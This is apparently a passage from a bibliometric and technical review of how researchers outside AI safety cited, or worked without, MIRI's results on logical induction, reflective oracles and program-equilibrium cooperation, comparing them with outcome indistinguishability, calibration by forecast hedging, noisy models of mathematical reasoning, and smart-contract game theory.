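Carré and colleagues analyse SPRIG itself with standard game theory. Each proof author has a private "type", the subjective probability that the proposed proof can be expanded to machine level. The axioms already determine whether it can, so this is logical uncertainty, but they treat it as economists treat any other private information. That suits their purpose, because they want to calculate how people with different information behave in equilibrium, whereas the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about the price of a particular statement by a given date. SPRIG also has a deadline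 for settling bets and produces an explicit record of which steps people questioned, and a logical inductor provides neither. The citation shows that at least one group outside AI safety knew and understood the logical induction result, although they did not need it for their analysis.

### What citation counts leave out

Each of the three results exists in at least two versions with separate records. Critch's journal article cites both the preprint and the workshop paper on FairBot, so adding their citation counts would count his article twice. Counting only one version would miss papers that cite only the other. The short version of *Logical Induction* is also easy to miss because its title doesn't include the words "logical induction".

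Databases also differ in coverage. The portal's list of works citing Tennenholtz leaves out the preprint by Barasz and colleagues and the paper by Cooper and colleagues, although both discuss his results. Of the six later works that discuss Löbian cooperation, the list includes only Critch's journal article and Oesterheld's 2018 paper. These omissions matter more for MIRI than for most economists, because much of the work that follows MIRI's results is in preprints and conference papers.

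Authors often cite themselves. Tennenholtz co-wrote "Strong mediated equilibrium", one of the 20 works on the portal's list. The first entry in an economics database's list of works citing Fortnow's paper is by Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam. Among works that discuss MIRI's results, the grain of truth paper shares two authors with the original paper on reflective oracles, and Taylor is also an author of the 2024 correction. Critch co-wrote both *Logical Induction* and ARCHES, which criticised it. A self-citation can still extend a result, as the grain of truth paper does, but it doesn't show that the result attracted other researchers.

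Counts of academic papers leave out a good deal of teaching and discussion. LessWrong's page on Garrabrant and colleagues' theory lists a 2021 intuitive guide by Mark Xu, which has 152 points from readers' votes, and a 2022 introduction for software engineers by Alex Flint, which has 163. A speaker also presented Garrabrant and colleagues' results at a Cambridge seminar in February 2018. The announcement said the talk would end with implications for the "value alignment problem", so the speaker was probably drawn to the subject at least partly by AI safety. Including posts and talks like these would raise the totals considerably, but mostly by adding people who already cared about AI risk.

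The numbers are also so small that one or two people's choice of subject can change them. Oesterheld wrote or co-wrote four of the 17 works that discuss MIRI's results, and Critch another three. Without those seven, the Löbian cooperation category would contain only the paper by Lin and colleagues.

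## Work on the same problems that does not use the results

Citation records show who mentioned MIRI's results, but not who worked on similar problems without using them. Since 2016, researchers outside AI safety have studied four such problems: how to make forecasts that pass every efficient test, how to describe mathematicians' uncertainty, whether players learn to play an equilibrium, and how a game changes when players commit to public programs.

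Each paper in this comparison had to appear in final form after the MIRI result it could have used, address a question on which that result bears, and have no author with known ties to AI safety. Only a complete reference list can show that a paper does not cite MIRI. Of the four papers for which complete lists settle the question, three cite no work by MIRI and one does. The papers on smart contracts are used only to compare methods, regardless of whom they cite. Four hand-picked papers are too few to show how common such omissions are.

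### Forecasts that no efficient test can fault

Suppose a hospital's program gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years. The patient will either survive or die, and nobody else has the same medical record, so it is unclear what would make 70% the right number. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) adapts an idea from cryptography and counts the forecasts as good enough if no efficient test can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities.

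A distinguisher is a program that receives a patient's record and an outcome, and answers 1 or 0. The forecasts meet the standard for a given class of distinguishers if, for every distinguisher in the class,

|chance of answering 1 on real outcomes − chance of answering 1 on simulated outcomes| ≤ ε.

Suppose 40% of patients survive, and the program gives every patient a 40% chance of survival. A fifth of the patients are over 70, and only 25% of those survive. A distinguisher that outputs 1 for survivors over 70 will output 1 in 5% of real cases (0.2 × 0.25) but 8% of simulated ones (0.2 × 0.4). The difference is three percentage points, so the program fails if ε is one percentage point, even though its average prediction is correct.

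A forecast between 0 and 1 can pass every efficient test even when the outcomes are not random. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the rest are certain to die, but no efficient program can tell which are which. A forecast of 50% for everyone then passes. A logical inductor's price of ten cents for the claim that a distant digit of π is 7 is justified in the same way.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits the program:

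- The board sees only patients and outcomes.
- It also sees the program's forecast for each of those patients.
- It can ask for a forecast for any patient, including an invented one.
- It can read the program's code.

If every distinguisher is a circuit with at most s logic gates, the first two levels require a forecasting circuit of size at most proportional to s/ε². With 1,000 gates per distinguisher and an ε of one percentage point, the forecasting circuit needs at most a constant times ten million gates, however complicated the process that decides who survives. The known bound for the third level, where each distinguisher can make q queries, is much larger: s multiplied by q to a power of order 1/ε². Under plausible assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, no forecasting program can meet the standard at the top two levels with a complexity polynomial in both the distinguishers'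 complexity and 1/ε. Dwork and colleagues argue from this difference that auditors should be able to query the risk-assessment software that courts use, instead of seeing only its past forecasts.

Distinguishers resemble the traders in logical induction, since both are efficient programs that test a set of probabilities for faults. But with distinguishers, a hospital can choose ε and the class of tests, then calculate how large a program it needs. The logical induction criterion covers all polynomial-time traders and gives no guarantee by any particular date, so reliable probabilities might come too late to help the hospital's patients.

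Logical induction also does two things that outcome indistinguishability does not. It prices mathematical sentences that may never be settled, whereas a hospital can learn from a random sample of patients whose outcomes it knows. Its prices for "φ", "ψ" and "φ or ψ" must also fit together logically in the limit, which forecasts for different patients need not do. Dwork and colleagues cite Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration*, on which logical induction also improves, but nothing by MIRI. Researchers have since continued to look for finite bounds. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), for example, studies how much data it takes to learn outcome-indistinguishable forecasts.

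### Calibration by hedging

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) proves the main theorems on calibrated forecasts with a single simple argument. The forecaster chooses each forecast so that, whatever happens, the new error tends to cancel past errors.

Suppose it has rained too often on days with forecasts near 60% and too rarely on days with forecasts near 70%. If the forecaster groups similar forecasts together, with weights that change smoothly, the past error must pass through zero somewhere in between, say at 64%. A forecast of 64% can hardly damage the record, whether or not it rains. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster repairs the past record without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather.

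For several events at once, they use a consequence of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Let y be a list of forecasts and f(y) a list of numbers, one for each event, that varies continuously with y. Then some list y satisfies

f(y) · (c − y) ≤ 0 for every possible list of outcomes c,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The fixed-point step in logical induction is a case of this theorem. If y is a list of prices, f(y) is the number of shares that the trading firm orders at those prices, and c records which shares pay a dollar, then the left side is the firm's profit. The theorem therefore guarantees prices at which the firm cannot profit in any world. Foster and Hart also use it to prove in a few lines that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

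Foster and Hart's forecaster corrects only the gap between forecasts and frequencies, whereas a logical inductor must withstand every efficient betting strategy. Foster and Hart touch on this difference in a footnote about stock prices, where they argue that if calibrated forecasts are easy to make, many traders will find similar ones and push the price towards them. This goes only part of the way to the hypothesis that no pattern of any kind in past prices yields a profit. The logical induction criterion requires something similar for every pattern that an efficient program can exploit, so it would have been a natural reference in that footnote.

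Foster and Hart's method has the advantage of being simple, though its guarantees also hold only in the long run. For events that either happen or don't, it requires little calculation and no list of all possible programs. With more than two possible outcomes, the deterministic version has to find a fixed point in every period, which is harder.

Foster and Hart also have practical uses in mind. Decision makers can use calibrated forecasts without studying how they were made. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasts were not calibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the forecasts suggested. When the retailer introduced a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers changed their habit.

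### Learning to play an equilibrium

Foster and Hart apply the same method to a repeated game. In every round, a fixed procedure uses past play to forecast the probability of each player's actions. All the players see this forecast and make nearly the best reply to it, and their replies change smoothly as the forecast changes. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Over the rounds in which the forecast is close to some value c, actual play averages close to c, because the forecasts are calibrated.
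2. In those rounds, the players' behaviour is close to their reply to c, because the replies change smoothly.
3. So the reply to c is close to c itself. Each player is making nearly the best reply to what the others really do, which is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

With probability 1, the proportion of rounds in which play is an approximate equilibrium tends to 100%. In Matching Pennies, for example, a forecast that the first player will usually show heads cannot stay accurate. The second player would reply with tails, calibrated forecasts would come to predict tails, and the first player would switch to tails to match.

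The first step requires forecasts that stay calibrated even when players act on them. Deterministic forecasts can do this if the test for calibration groups nearby forecasts together. Earlier methods drew each forecast at random and kept it secret until the players had acted. They led only to correlated equilibria, a weaker kind in which players' choices may depend on a common signal.

These players need no grain of truth, because they have no prior beliefs about each other's strategies. The forecasting procedure requires only the number of actions each player has. Foster and Hart remark, about forecasting in general, that with the wrong prior "a lot of the charm of Bayesian methods is lost". Their players share the forecast, much as the players in Wyeth and colleagues' paper share an oracle. But anyone who knows the procedure and the history of play can compute the forecast, whereas a reflective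 oracle is at best limit computable.

Foster and Hart's players look only at the current round. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they would nearly always defect, because defection is the best reply to any forecast. Kalai and Lehrer's players also consider future rounds and can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a defection. Foster and Hart therefore offer a simpler explanation of how people might come to play the equilibrium of a single round, but they do not solve the grain of truth problem.

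Economists also ask which of many equilibria learning will select. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) argues that in some repeated games, patient rational learners will not settle into repeating an equilibrium of the single round, so learning must favour some equilibria over others. It was published before the grain of truth paper, so it could not have cited it. Reflective oracles would be of limited help with its question, because the theory does not choose among equilibria. Foster and Hart's paper is the only work on learning in games in this comparison that came after the grain of truth paper, so it is little evidence about economists in general.

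### Mathematicians as random processes

*Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020), by the physicist David Wolpert and the philosopher David Kinney, comes closest to the subject of logical induction. It describes the community of mathematicians as a machine that repeats three steps, with some randomness in each. The machine adds questions to a list of open problems, tries to answer them, and moves any answers to a list of accepted claims, from which it may occasionally remove one. Wolpert and Kinney suggest identifying mathematics with what such a community would accept in the far future.

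In Wolpert and Kinney's model, mathematicians are uncertain partly because any proof they have found may contain a mistake, whereas the uncertainty in logical induction comes from not yet having had time to find a proof.

The model is meant to justify two habits of real mathematicians. One is to trust a claim more when several lines of reasoning support it. The other is abduction, or believing a claim more because it would explain something already known. Suppose a mathematician gives conjecture A a probability of 50% and conjecture B a probability of 40%, but would give B 60% if A were true. If someone then proves B, Bayes' rule gives

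new probability of A = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 75%.

Both probabilities rise by the same factor, 1.5. This follows from the laws of probability alone, so it also holds for the limiting prices of a logical inductor. But the calculation doesn't show that the mathematician's beliefs are related to the truth.

In *A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science*, Wolpert and Kinney (2022) compare a mathematician with an "oracle", which they suggest imagining as the mathematicians of the far future. They call the mathematician calibrated if the mathematician's predictions of the oracle's answers are accurate enough on average. They prove that if a calibrated mathematician's confidence in a claim rises with each new line of evidence, so does the probability that the oracle will accept the claim. They also prove a similar theorem for abduction.

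These theorems assume calibration but give no method for achieving it. A logical inductor could have supplied one for questions that the axioms settle. Wolpert and Kinney, by contrast, discuss Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm in their survey of earlier work and describe it as a special case of their own framework. They also cite a 2013 paper by Christiano and colleagues on probabilistic logic.

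Wolpert and Kinney object that the standard of good reasoning in logical induction is "entirely internal", because it only forbids inconsistencies that someone could exploit efficiently. This is not quite right, because the probabilities must also come to agree with what the deductive process proves, which they do not influence. They add that logical induction provides no way to ask about the probabilities that a different reasoner would give. That is true of physical reasoners, but a logical inductor can assign probabilities to claims about the output of any program, including another inductor.

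Their deeper reason for a separate framework is that they want to cover more than logical induction does. They don't want to fix one set of axioms, they allow for the possibility that mathematics contains contradictions, and they treat scientists' predictions about the physical universe in a similar way to mathematics. The paper appeared in *Foundations of Physics*, according to the Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert is a professor. The journal has quite different readers from the conferences where MIRI published.

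### Contracts that everyone can read

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can inspect the contract, and the blockchain will carry it out even if its owner later changes their mind. Games between readable programs can therefore arise in practice. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a game as a tree of possible moves and a contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's future moves.

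Contracts that remove the same moves count as the same contract, even if they are written differently. This avoids the fragility of programs that compare texts, such as Howard's MIRROR, and requires no proofs.

Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can deploy contracts one after the other. The first player's contract cooperates if the second player's contract commits to cooperation, and defects otherwise. The second player reads this contract and can earn 2 by committing to cooperate or at most 1 otherwise, so both players cooperate. Showing this doesn't require Löb's theorem, as it does for two FairBots, because the second player already knows the first contract when choosing.

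This solution needs an outside enforcer, and it can favour whoever deploys a contract first. In an example from Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, one player uses a contract to commit to ruining both players unless the other accepts an outcome where the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. Without the contract, nobody would believe the threat, because carrying it out would ruin the first player too.

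Later papers mostly study such dangers. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) and *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) examine how commitments can undermine a system, and *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) looks for games that are safe from such commitments. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) proves that contracts create a new equilibrium in a game between an impatient buyer and two or more vendors. MIRI's researchers wanted to know how programs that read each other could cooperate, but blockchain designers also need to know how people could use such programs against a blockchain.

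If every player sees all earlier moves, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's algorithm finds the equilibrium of a game with two contracts in time proportional to the number of positions multiplied by the number of possible endings. With no limit on the number of contracts, finding the equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Running a contract that searched for proofs, as FairBot does, would also be difficult, because the blockchain limits how long a contract can run and users have to pay for its execution.

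### Why a citation may be missing

The table lists the four papers with complete reference lists.

| Paper | Closest MIRI result | Does it cite MIRI? |
|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues, 2020 | Logical induction | No |
| Wolpert and Kinney, 2020 | Logical induction | No |
| Foster and Hart, final version 2021 | Logical induction and the grain of truth theorem | No |
| Wolpert and Kinney, 2022 | Logical induction | Yes |

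A researcher may leave out a result because they have never heard of it, because it answers a different question, or because they have a better tool. Readers cannot tell which reason applies from a missing citation alone.

In a short 2020 essay, Wolpert and Kinney proposed that noisy reasoning might solve the problem of logical omniscience, the assumption that people know everything their axioms imply. They did not mention that Garrabrant and colleagues had addressed the problem four years earlier. They may not have known about the result, or they may have known but had no room to discuss it. By 2022 they did know about it, but they did not use it in their proofs and still listed logical omniscience as a subject for future work.

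Foster and Hart had a draft by April 2016, five months before *Logical Induction* appeared, so they did not begin their project by ignoring MIRI's solution. They also do not cite *Defensive Forecasting*, which uses much the same hedging idea and has nothing to do with AI safety, although they cite another paper by Vovk. Their omission of a relevant paper is therefore not a sign of prejudice against MIRI.

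The most plausible reason Dwork and colleagues did not use MIRI's results is that they had a better tool for their question, because anyone auditing a hospital's program needs error bounds that apply to a finite amount of data. That tool would not help someone who wanted probabilities for unproved theorems. Similarly, enforceable contracts work well on a blockchain but are no use to two programs with nobody to enforce their promises.

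Papers that discuss a MIRI result but use another method are better evidence than papers that don't mention it. Wolpert and Kinney wanted a standard outside the reasoner, ARC wanted estimates that follow the structure of an argument, and Cooper and colleagues wanted programs that don't have to prove anything about their opponents. None of them claimed MIRI's theorems were wrong.
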